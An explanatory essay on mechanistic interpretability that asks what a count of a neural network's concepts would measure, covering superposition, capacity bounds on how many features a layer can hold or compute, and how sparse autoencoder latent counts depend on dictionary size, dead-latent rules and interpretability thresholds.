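# Counting the concepts in a neural network and measuring the parsimony of its representations

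## What would a count of a network's concepts be a count of?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on examples. A language model trained on text in this way learns to distinguish French from English, and a match report from a tax form, although nobody gave it a list of such distinctions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, would like to list the distinctions a network makes, count them, and find out whether one network uses fewer than another.

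A count of a network's concepts would be a count of the properties or kinds that the network can distinguish, such as "mentions tennis". Several quantities could reasonably be called "the number of concepts", and they differ even in a toy case with nine possible inputs, so a better measuring instrument would not by itself settle the count.

### Features as directions

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as n numbers, called activations, which form a vector h in an n-dimensional space. Each of the n positions is called a neuron. In language models, most neurons do not track just one concept, so we cannot count concepts simply by counting neurons. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) mentions a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

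Researchers therefore look for features along arbitrary directions in the space, which need not line up with neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, whether or not any method has found it. This definition is hard to make much more precise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three alternatives. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, including odd mixtures of "cat" and "car". The second requires that humans understand the feature, which excludes a chemical structure that only a protein-folding network has discovered. They settled loosely on the third, which defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. The first definition makes the number of features absurdly large, and the second ties it to human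 vocabulary.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations are sums of feature directions:

$$h(x) \approx f_1(x)\,w_1 + f_2(x)\,w_2 + \dots + f_M(x)\,w_M$$

Here M is the number of features, $w_j$ is the direction for feature j, and $f_j(x)$ measures how strongly feature j is present in the input x. On a typical input, only a small number k of the features are present, and the other terms are zero. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

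The formula allows a layer to represent more features (M) than it has dimensions (n), which is called superposition. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must then overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which stores two on-off features in one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive h means that the first feature is present, a negative h means that the second is, and the scheme fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each is present independently with probability p, that happens with probability $p^2$, which is tiny for rare features. Recovering the features requires a nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero, because the best purely linear readout explains half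 the variance of each feature, however rare they are. A nonlinear readout can therefore recover two features from this one dimension, while a linear readout can recover none by any strict standard of accuracy. Capacity bounds limit how many features a real layer can store this way.

### The sparse autoencoder

In a trained network nobody knows the directions $w_j$ beforehand. The most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of many. Its encoder turns h into m numbers, and its decoder turns them back into an approximation of h:

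$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU is the step that sets negative numbers to zero. Each of the m units is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, so $\hat h$ is again a weighted sum of directions. The collection of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes all latent activity, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with few latents. A larger λ makes the description sparser but the reconstruction worse. Some versions omit the second term and keep only the k largest latents on each input. Without any pressure towards sparsity, a dictionary with many more latents than dimensions could reconstruct its inputs without separating them into distinct components.

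A latent is only a candidate for a feature. The researcher also chooses the dictionary size, m, before training starts, which makes it awkward to treat m as a finding.

### Nine compound concepts or six simple ones

Suppose a network receives pictures of single shapes, each of which is red, green or blue and is a circle, a square or a triangle. Nine compound concepts ("blue square", "red circle" and so on) can describe the pictures, with exactly one applying to each. Six simple concepts, three colours and three forms, can also describe them, with two applying to each. Thorpe devised examples of this kind in 1989 to illustrate codes in the brain, and Olah (2023) applied them to artificial networks in *Distributed Representations*.

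Primitives are the items in an inventory that aren't built from its other items, and whether there are six or nine of them depends on which list we start from. "Blue square" is a compound of "blue" and "square" if we start from the six colors and shapes, but if we start from the nine combinations, "blue" is the compound, short for "blue circle or blue square or blue triangle". Nothing about the pictures makes either list the basic one, because anything we can state about them with one list, including how often each picture appears, we can also state with the other.

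The six-item list is shorter, but it uses two items to describe each picture, while the nine-item list uses one. Which list is more economical therefore depends on whether we count the items in the list or the items used per picture. An SAE's loss measures economy per picture. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the coloured shapes to make this point. A small dictionary may learn the six simple latents, but in a larger one the loss favours the nine compounds, since only one latent then has to be active. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length one, two latents at strength 1 incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single "blue square" latent pointing between them gives the same reconstruction at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ.

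The network's activations are more informative than the pictures. A network might store colour and form separately and add them, so that the step from red square to blue square is the same vector as the step from red circle to blue circle. If it gives each combination an unrelated direction, the two steps differ. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how many dimensions the activations should occupy in each case. With three colours and three forms, they should occupy 4 dimensions if colour and form are stored separately and 8 if each of the nine combinations has an unrelated direction. Neither scheme loses predictive accuracy when colour and form vary independently, so predictive success does not favour either.

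They tested which scheme networks learn by training small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on artificial sequences. Five hidden processes ran side by side, and each token stood for one combination of their outputs, though the training data didn't mark it as one. Storing the processes separately takes 10 dimensions, while storing them jointly takes 242. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations; joint storage would have needed 135. When the researchers added noise that made separate storage lossy, the networks still used about ten dimensions at first and more only later. This is decent evidence that small networks tend to learn the "simple concepts" scheme when the structure of the data allows it. However, the comparison relied on knowing the hidden processes in advance, and nobody knows them for ordinary text.

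Even a clean result like this leaves some choice about what to count. The additive network, with its 4 dimensions, has six simple concepts if we count the values of each variable, or two if we count only the variables, colour and form. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) contrasts interpretability research, where "feature" may mean a neuron, a direction or a component of a circuit, with causal representation learning, which starts by assuming that a fixed set of variables generated the data. In causal representation learning, the natural count here is two. The geometry doesn't rule out the nine-item dictionary either, since that dictionary rebuilds the additive network's activations perfectly by giving "blue square" the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions.

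### Readable, used, posited, or needed for a description

A count of concepts could be a count of the properties a decoder can read from the activations. This number is large and depends heavily on the decoder. In a network with one neuron for each of the nine combinations, a linear readout can pick out any set of them, such as "blue circle or red triangle". There are 510 such sets, excluding the empty set and the full one. In the additive network, an exact linear readout can pick out only 12, the six simple concepts and their negations. Olah points out that a linear probe would find "red" in the nine-neuron network, but that it seems wrong to credit that network with a "red" feature. That seems right, at least if nothing later in the network groups the red neurons together.

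Later computation may not use all the information that can be decoded from a network. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four aspects of representation: whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. A rat in a maze could encode the texture of the walls in a usable format but never draw on it while looking for food. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a human case, in which visual category can be decoded from broad parts of the visual system but only some of those representations predict how people categorise. The usual test for use is to remove or alter the information and check whether later states or behaviour change as expected. If our network only has to answer "is it blue?", form may be fully readable in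 an early layer but have no effect on later computation, so the number of concepts in use could be one.

A third quantity is the number of things the network posits, or treats as existing. Suppose a network follows a coloured shape through a video and predicts that it will come out from behind a screen with its colour unchanged. The network uses "blue" to track the shape, but it posits only the persisting shape. If it used six concepts to do this, it would still posit one object. Quine drew a related distinction between a theory's ontology and its ideology. There does not seem to be an agreed test for what a network posits. The closest thing in Baker and colleagues' account is their discussion of error. A person who puts on prism glasses reaches to the wrong side because her visual system misplaces the object, yet her visual states carry as much information about its position as before, so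 measures of information cannot detect the mistake. Positing something means being open to such a mistake, so evidence about positing would have to include cases where the network acts on something that is not there.

Finally, one might count the items that a researcher's description needs. The nine-latent and six-latent dictionaries both describe the additive network completely, but they give different counts. The count would be a fact about the network if one description were privileged. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller ones). After comparing dictionaries of different sizes on the same network, they doubted that SAEs supply such a set and advised researchers to choose the size that suits the task.

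The hope for a privileged description depends on what Smith, in the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, calls the strong form of the feature hypothesis. The weak form, which has plenty of evidence, holds that networks represent some things as directions. The strong form holds that any mechanism in the network decomposes usefully into such directions. Smith warns that many confirmed examples of the weak form do little to support the strong one. A count of directions needs the strong form, since otherwise the network may be doing important work that no direction represents. In a later review, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong, and that dictionaries are more useful for exploration than for finding a network's true variables.

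The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that it sometimes means an internal component and sometimes the property of the input that the component represents. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. A network with two neurons for "blue square" and one for each of eight other combinations has ten vehicles and nine contents.

### Six levels of claim

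Shi and colleagues sort the evidence about features into six levels, according to the strength of the claim being made. They do not apply the levels to coloured shapes, but doing so shows how much the count can change. Suppose that all nine pictures occur in the additive network's data, and that the only later computation is a readout along the "blue" direction that answers whether the shape is blue.

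| Level | Claim about a feature | Count in this network |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a guess without them | 510 |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature within a stated error | 12, for exact linear decoders |
| L3, identification | Samples of activations suffice to recover the feature's own direction | Not fixed without further assumptions |
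| L4, functional substitution | Rebuilt activations can replace the originals without a change in behaviour | 1 is enough; 6 and 9 also pass |
| L5, causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | 1, given a rule against double counting |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts new counterfactuals to which nobody fitted it | 1, if "blue" keeps predicting correctly |

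The activations here do not uniquely identify the six directions, even when everyone agrees that there are six. Every picture has one colour and one form, so adding any fixed vector to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three form directions leaves the activations exactly the same.

Counting at the causal level requires a rule for when two interventions act on the same feature. Adding the "blue square", "blue circle" or "blue triangle" direction also pushes the answer towards yes, so without such a rule the count is four or more. Shi and colleagues make the general point that a causal criterion needs an extra condition before it can be used for counting if repeated or rescaled directions can satisfy it. They list a capacity measure for causally relevant features among the open questions. The last level can distinguish accounts that the others cannot, although none of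 the six levels is about what the network posits. For a blue hexagon, an account in terms of "blue" predicts a yes, while an account that lists three blue compounds has no entry.

The levels are not strictly ordered. A later layer may use a feature that no decoder recovers accurately, and a substitute can preserve the network's behaviour while computing it differently. The levels also give different counts in real networks. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Bal compared a published dictionary for GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, with probe directions for 83 concepts. For seven concepts, the dictionary had a latent that pointed in roughly the same direction as the probe, and one of those seven had no causal effect. The count from this experiment could therefore be 83, 7 or 6, and the 7 depends on how closely the directions must match.

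Shi and colleagues also reviewed fifty open questions from earlier work about superposition and dictionaries. They mark three as reformulated, including "How many features does a model have?" They split this question into the number of features a layer can represent, the number a decoder can read jointly, the number a network can compute, and the number of latents in a dictionary, which is a training choice. The first three are capacities, so they limit how many features a network could have but don't determine how many a particular trained network has.

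The survey proposes a "packing degree", which is the number of features per dimension that a chosen kind of decoder can recover from a fixed list, within a set tolerance. Shi and colleagues found no report of this number for any trained network. Measuring it requires a list of candidate features, and a high score would give a lower bound on the total number of features without showing that the list is complete.

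## How many features can a layer hold?

A layer can hold more features than its number of dimensions, n, through superposition, in which feature directions don't have to be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then reconstruct all five through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Networks of the same kind without the ReLU never kept more features than they had dimensions, however rare the features were.

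How many features a layer can hold depends on how many are active at once, which decoder reads them, and how much error we tolerate. The published bounds rest on different assumptions about all three, so they can look contradictory. To compare them, we will use an example layer with n = 4,096 dimensions and M = 1,000,000 features, of which k = 64 are active on any one input.

### Two features in one dimension

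The scheme h = f₁ − f₂, with each feature present independently with probability p, is small enough to work out by hand. A ReLU decoder, which estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), fails only when both features are present, so each feature has an average squared error of p². Someone who ignored h and always guessed the feature's average value would have an error of p(1−p), which is the feature's variance. R-squared, the share of that variance for which the decoder accounts, is

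$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This comes to 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, and it tends to 1 as the features become rarer.

The best linear decoder is stuck at one half. Its R-squared is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1−p) and the variance of h is 2p(1−p), so

$$R^2 = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

for every p. Rarity doesn't help here because f₂ contributes as much variance to h as f₁ does, and making both features rarer shrinks the signal and the noise together.

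If we require an R-squared of at least 0.95, this layer has a packing degree of 2 with a ReLU decoder, provided p is below about 0.048, and 0 with a linear decoder.

Sharing the dimension isn't always better. A network could instead use the whole dimension for f₁ and always output the average for f₂, which gives a total error of p(1−p). Sharing gives 2p², which is lower only when p is below 1/3. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying how rare both features were and how important the second was. Depending on the setting, the second feature was not represented, shared the dimension with the first, or used the whole dimension, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

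Three feature directions can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If exactly one feature is present, at any positive strength, a ReLU decoder recovers it perfectly, because the readings for the other two are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. But the three directions sum to zero, so an input with all three features at equal strength produces the same activations as an input with none, and no decoder can tell the two apart. Three features fit into two dimensions only if the data never contain that pattern, or contain it so rarely that the error doesn't matter.

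### How far apart the directions can be

With a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound gives the least possible amount. Suppose every direction has length one, and put all the dot products between directions into an M × M table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to M, but at most n of them can differ from zero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when those n eigenvalues are equal, and then it is M²/n. Taking away the M ones on the diagonal leaves M(M−n)/n for the squared overlaps. There are M(M−1) entries off the diagonal, and the largest squared overlap cannot be below the average one, so

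$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{M-n}{n(M-1)}}$$

For our layer this is about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89 degrees.

The Welch bound sets a minimum for the overlap but does not limit the number of features, M. As M approaches infinity, the bound rises only to 1/√n, and with a million features it is already within 0.2 per cent of that value.

Choosing directions at random is enough to get many that are nearly perpendicular. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use directions in n dimensions whose entries are +1/√n or −1/√n, with random signs. The chance that two of these overlap by more than μ is at most 2exp(−nμ²/2), so at least exp(nμ²/4) directions can coexist with no pair overlapping by more than μ. In 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees about 28,000 directions if we tolerate overlaps of 0.1, a million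 at about 0.12, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at 0.2. This is why people often say that a layer can store exponentially many features.

However, directions that are nearly perpendicular in pairs can still interfere badly when k features are added together. Suppose k is 64 and we read a feature by projecting the activations onto its direction. If the other 63 active features each overlap with it by 0.0156 and all have the same sign, the interference is about 0.98, nearly as large as the feature itself. If their signs are random, the typical interference is only about 0.12. A decoder that must work even when all the signs match needs a much wider layer than one that usually encounters random signs.

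### Shares of a dimension

Another way to describe crowding is to ask what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum includes j = i, so C is 1 when the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others and falls as it overlaps more with them. Elhage and colleagues had already defined the same quantity, which they called feature dimensionality. Each member of an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2, each corner of the triangle 2/3, and each corner of the pentagon 2/5. The total over all features is at most n. The pentagon reaches this limit, since its five capacities add up to 2 in two dimensions.

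This total limits the sum of the shares but not how small each share can be. A million features in 4,096 dimensions can each have about 0.004 of a dimension. Whether that is enough again depends on the decoder. Scherlis and colleagues point out that C can also be interpreted as the squared correlation between a feature and a linear readout along the feature's own direction. This explains why C is 1/2 in the two-feature example, where the best linear decoder has an R-squared of exactly 1/2.

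Shi and colleagues give a more general version of the limit. If the features are uncorrelated, the R-squared values that any linear readout achieves add up to at most n, whatever directions it uses. At most about 4,550 features in our layer could therefore reach an R-squared of 0.9 under a linear readout. So the first intuition, that the number of dimensions caps the number of features, is nearly right for linear decoding scored by the share of variance explained, but it fails for the ReLU decoder above.

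Capacity also helps to explain which features a layer represents. Scherlis and colleagues analysed a small network with squared activations, in which the loss can be written in terms of capacities and the lengths of the feature directions. At the lowest loss, very important features get a full dimension each, unimportant ones get nothing, and those in between may share the remaining dimensions. Sharing lowers the loss only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, large values. An on-off feature, centred and rescaled, has a kurtosis above 3 if it is present on fewer than about 21 per cent of inputs. The exact threshold is specific to this toy network, but the general pattern agrees with what Elhage and colleagues saw in theirs.

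### Recovering features by search or by a linear readout

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how many measurements are enough to recover a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. A layer's activations are such measurements of its features' values. If at most k of M features are active, a width of order k log(M/k) is enough to recover all their values exactly. For our layer, that is 64 × ln(15,625), or about 620 dimensions with constants omitted, and the layer has more than six times that many.

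The decoder that achieves this is called basis pursuit. Among all the lists of feature values that would have produced the observed activations, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This requires a search for every input, and it works only if the feature directions are suitable. Random directions work, but those of the 120-degree triangle don't, even though they are spread as evenly as possible. We can't assume that a trained network's directions are suitable.

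Each neuron in a network's next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a simple nonlinear step; it does not run basis pursuit. Garg and colleagues therefore separate linear representation from linear accessibility, the further claim that a fixed linear readout can recover each feature's value from the activations. They ask how wide a layer must be to have both. The readout must recover every feature's value to within an error ε, on every input with at most k active features whose values lie between −1 and 1.

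A width of order k² log M is enough. The construction uses random directions with overlaps below ε/k, so the total interference stays below ε even if all k active features interfere in the same direction. For our layer, k² ln M is about 57,000, fourteen times the number of dimensions available. The gap between the two standards grows with k. The following widths are for a million features, using natural logarithms and omitting constants.

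| Active features, k | Sparse recovery, k ln(M/k) | Linear readout, k² ln M |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 220 |
| 16 | 180 | 3,500 |
| 64 | 620 | 57,000 |
| 256 | 2,100 | 910,000 |

A layer with 4,096 dimensions is wide enough for every row of the table according to the sparse-recovery figures, but only when k is 17 or less according to the linear-readout figures. Doubling k harms a linear readout more than adding a vast number of rarely used features, because the required width grows only with the logarithm of M.

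The last column gives the order of magnitude of a width that suffices, so it can't by itself show that a layer is too narrow. Garg and colleagues also prove that a width of order (k²/log k) log(M/k) is necessary. Their argument runs roughly as follows. Multiplying the readout by the feature directions gives an M × M table whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table's rank is at most n, and a theorem by Alon implies that if n is small, the other entries, which measure interference between features, can't all be small. Applying this to one large group of features after another gives so many interfering pairs that some feature must have interference from at least 2k others. At least k of those push in the same direction, so the readout fails when exactly those k are active.

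For our layer that necessary width is of order 9,500, again more than 4,096. However, the theorem has a condition that ties ε to k and M. With k = 64 and a million features, ε would have to exceed 1.14, which is larger than any feature value, so the theorem does not apply to our layer. The layer is easily wide enough for sparse recovery but may be too narrow for a linear readout. The omitted constants could also matter a lot. With the constants in Garg and colleagues' construction, an error of 1/2 would require about 900,000 dimensions, nearly as many as the million needed to give each feature its own dimension.

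The earlier limit on R-squared is compatible with this result because the two use different measures of error. A linear readout can account for most of the variance of only about n features, but for small k it can recover exponentially many to within ε. If all million features are equally common, each is present on 64 inputs in a million, so an on-off feature has a variance of about 0.000064. A readout that is typically off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, more than a hundred times the variance, so its R-squared is far below zero. Yet rounding the same readout at 1/2 will nearly always give the right answer about whether the feature is present. Either measure could define what it means for a layer to hold a feature. I don't think the mathematics favours one, although rounding seems closer to what a neuron with a ReLU and a negative bias can do.

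Garg and colleagues show that, for on-off features, adding a bias and a ReLU to each linear readout doesn't change the order of the width needed in the worst case. The ReLU decoder in the two-feature example did better only on average, since it still fails whenever both features are present. A worst-case guarantee must cover all of the roughly 10²⁹⁵ ways to choose 64 features from a million, but ordinary text will never contain more than a tiny fraction of them. A network could therefore do well on the inputs it receives with far fewer dimensions than the guarantee requires.

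The same work complicates counting features by their directions, because the direction that represents a feature can differ from the direction that reads it out. A feature is accessible as long as its readout direction is nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representation directions. Garg and colleagues construct layers in which every feature is accessible even though all the representation directions point almost the same way. These directions share a large component that does not affect the readouts. A researcher who merged similar directions before counting would treat those features as one. Such layers are impossible if both kinds of direction must have lengths close to one, but trained networks are not guaranteed to meet that condition.

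### The limit set by numerical precision

So far the activations have been exact real numbers, and a single one can encode any amount of information in its digits. Without a limit on precision, the number of dimensions alone therefore doesn't limit how much information a layer can hold. But hardware stores each activation with finite precision. If each of the n activations lies between −R and R, and values closer together than δ are indistinguishable, the layer has at most (1 + 2R/δ)ⁿ distinguishable states, so it can carry at most n log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits.

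With 256 distinguishable levels per activation, our layer can carry 32,768 bits. If any combination of on-off features could occur, each feature would need one bit, and the layer could hold 32,768 features, or eight per dimension. Sparse features need far fewer bits. Specifying which 64 of a million features are active takes only about 980. If we keep k at 64 and increase M until this takes all 32,768 bits, M reaches about 10¹⁵⁵. No decoder that a network could run would recover features from such a code, and the figure mainly shows how little information theory limits the count when few features are active. The information limit is still the only one here that holds for any choice of directions or decoder.

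### Computing with features

The features a layer stores are useful only if later layers can compute with them, for example to detect that a passage is both in French and about tennis. Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for the tasks they study, a network with n neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although it can represent exponentially many.

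The proof counts possible tasks. Consider a network that receives M on-off features in superposition and must output them in a prescribed new order, also in superposition. The same architecture must be able to produce any order, with only the weights determining which one. There are M! possible orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂(M!) bits, or roughly M log₂ M. A fixed number of n × n weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, contains only on the order of n² bits. For a million features, log₂(M!) is about 18.5 million bits. One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 8 bits per weight contains 134 million, so the bound allows a million features but rules out more than about 6.3 million. The same argument applies to networks that must compute a prescribed list of ANDs, each of which is true when two particular input features are both present. It still holds if the network may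 err on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, as long as that share is less than half.

Adler and Shavit also build a network that nearly meets the limit, with a width of order √M log M (about 14,000 for a million features, constants omitted). Each AND gets a random set of neurons, and each of its two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in that set. A bias of −1 then leaves those neurons positive only if both inputs are present. The sets overlap by chance, so neurons sometimes fire when they shouldn't, but averaging over each set and rounding removes these errors. A fuller version separately handles inputs that feed many ANDs, since they would otherwise cause too much interference.

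The separation between representing and computing is a real theorem, but it rests on assumptions that a language model need not satisfy:

- The features are on-off, and the lower bound already holds when only two are active at a time. Extending the construction to k active features multiplies its cost by a factor of order k·2ᵏ log M, which for k = 64 exceeds 10²¹.
- The number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed.
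- The outputs come in a prescribed order. If any order will do, the known lower bound is weaker.
- The limit applies to an architecture that can perform *every* task in the family, each with suitable weights. A network built for one particular task may compute more.

The last assumption matters most for counting. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and others that computes the AND of every pair of M superposed inputs with a width of only √M, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of active inputs is fixed. That is about M²/2 outputs, many more than n²/log n. This doesn't contradict the bound, because "all pairs" is a single task and the weights don't need to encode which pairs to compute. So n²/log n isn't necessarily the maximum number of features in a given trained layer.

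Hänni and others also found that in suitable random one-layer networks, without training, a linear readout can recover the AND of any pair of features, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. A researcher might therefore successfully train thousands of probes for combinations such as "French and about tennis" or "French and about cookery" in a network that has never learned to use any of those combinations.

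### What training does with the room

All these results assume that we already know M, the number of features a layer represents, and k, the number usually active. Someone who knew both could use the results to work out which decoders can recover the features. But the width of a layer gives only an upper limit on the number of features in it, and for representation that limit is so high that it excludes almost nothing.

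A trained layer may also represent far fewer features than it has room for. In the experiment with five features in two dimensions, the network represented two, four or five features depending on how rare they were. The training objective matters as well. Shi and colleagues recount a series of experiments in which networks with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. An early result suggested that such a network computes more than 50 of these functions, but a later study traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the features in the target. On a clean version of the task, trained with the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When the researchers instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, the network spread its 50 neurons across all 100 features, though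 its outputs were somewhat weaker.

The evidence for language models is more indirect. Liu and others reasoned that if many features share a layer of width n and their directions are spread out evenly, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/n. The part of the loss due to interference should then fall in proportion to 1/n as layers get wider. Across a set of open-weight language models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted value of 1. This is consistent with the idea that these models rely heavily on superposition, but it doesn't establish that interference causes the trend. The result also can't be used to estimate the number of features, M, because the predicted overlap hardly depends on M once M is much larger than n.

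Most of the bounds also assume that every feature has a direction, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists several studies that report counterexamples. If a layer also stores features in some other way, the limits for linear readouts don't apply to those features, but the limit from numerical precision still does.

Researchers therefore have to estimate the number of features in a particular trained network from its activations.

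## What number does a sparse autoencoder give?

Researchers usually estimate the number of features in a trained layer by training a sparse autoencoder on its activations and counting the latents. They choose the dictionary size, discard latents that never fire, and sometimes also discard those that nobody can interpret. The total depends on the choices made at each step, and the largest published totals probably reflect the researchers' computing budgets more than the number of features in the network.

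### From activations to a published count

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2023) give enough detail in *Towards Monosemanticity* to follow a count from start to finish. They studied a small transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They collected 8 billion samples of that layer's activations and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Most of their analysis is of one SAE with 4,096 latents, or eight per neuron. The count would have started 32 times higher if they had focused on the largest SAE.

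During training, some latents go dead, meaning that they stop firing on any input. They usually stay dead, because a latent that never activates receives no signal about how to change its weights. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset their dead latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 per cent, even in their largest dictionary, by starting each latent with matching encoder and decoder weights and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Two teams could therefore use the same network and dictionary size and report very different numbers of live latents.

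The count also depends on the definition of "dead". Of the 4,096 latents, 168 never fired in 100 million examples. Another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million and had other unusual properties, so Bricken and colleagues excluded them too, leaving 3,636. Gao and colleagues instead call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). A latent that fires on average once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead by that rule, but it would usually fire at least once in 100 million.

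The last filter is interpretability. One of Bricken's co-authors scored a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant roughly that the unit was quite interpretable. The latents were clearly easier to understand, with a median score of 12 compared with 0 for the neurons. Counting the interpretable latents requires a pass mark. If 70 per cent of the sampled latents passed (an invented figure), about 2,500 of the 3,636 latents would count as interpretable, and a stricter mark would give fewer.

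A latent can also pass with the wrong explanation. Gao and colleagues describe one that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word *stop*" scored well on an automated test, because the test mainly measured whether an explanation covered the cases where the latent fires and did little to penalize false alarms. They found that this problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific.

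### Early searches for the right dictionary size

If a layer has a definite number of features, M, we might find M by training dictionaries of many sizes and looking for a sign that one is big enough. The AI safety company Conjecture tried this in a 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The researchers first made synthetic activations with a known number of features. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and added together about five at a time, with random strengths. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together.

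To score a dictionary, they took each true direction, found the latent whose direction was closest to it, and averaged the cosine similarities. A score of 1 means the dictionary contains every true direction exactly. With a suitable sparsity penalty λ, dictionaries between one and eight times the true size scored close to 1. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because an SAE could have reconstructed the data well using different directions.

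Nobody can compute this score for a real network, so they looked for signs of the right size that don't require knowing the true directions:

- **Dead latents.** On the synthetic data, these almost never appeared until the dictionary had more latents than there were true features, unless λ was too large.
- **A plateau in the loss.** If the dictionary is big enough, there is a range of λ over which the reconstruction error hardly changes. If it is too small, any increase in sparsity makes the reconstruction worse.
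- **Agreement between dictionaries.** Two dictionaries that have both found the true directions must resemble each other, whereas two wrong ones can be wrong in different ways.

Agreement between dictionaries is weaker evidence that a dictionary is complete than it seems. Conjecture's researchers mention that a dictionary that is too small might learn only the most common features. It would then match a larger dictionary almost perfectly despite missing most of the features.

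They then applied all three tests to a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters and 256 dimensions. The results didn't agree on a number. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, which would imply more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension. The loss levelled off at around 32,000 latents but had no clear peak. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions, so the agreement test gave no reliable answer.

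One of the researchers later regretted publishing the figure of 100,000, because many readers took it more seriously than he intended. He strongly suspected that the SAEs needed more training. He also thought it had been a mistake to divide the sparsity penalty by the number of latents. This weakened the penalty as dictionaries grew and made the right settings harder to find.

A more basic reason the method worked only on the synthetic data is probably that every synthetic activation was an exact sum of a few directions from a fixed list of 512. Once 512 latents matched those directions, an extra latent had nothing left to reconstruct, and the sparsity penalty pushed it towards zero. In a real network, an extra latent can nearly always reduce the error a little, perhaps by representing a rarer concept, a narrower version of a concept that already has a latent, or a regularity in the noise.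 So there may be no dictionary size at which extra latents become useless.

Conjecture's researchers suggested several explanations, which have different implications for M. If the dictionaries were too small, the layer could have far more than 100,000 features. If the activations contain irreducible noise, some latents may have stayed alive by fitting it, and M could be much lower. A feature might also correspond to a range of directions rather than one, and then it is unclear what the method should count.

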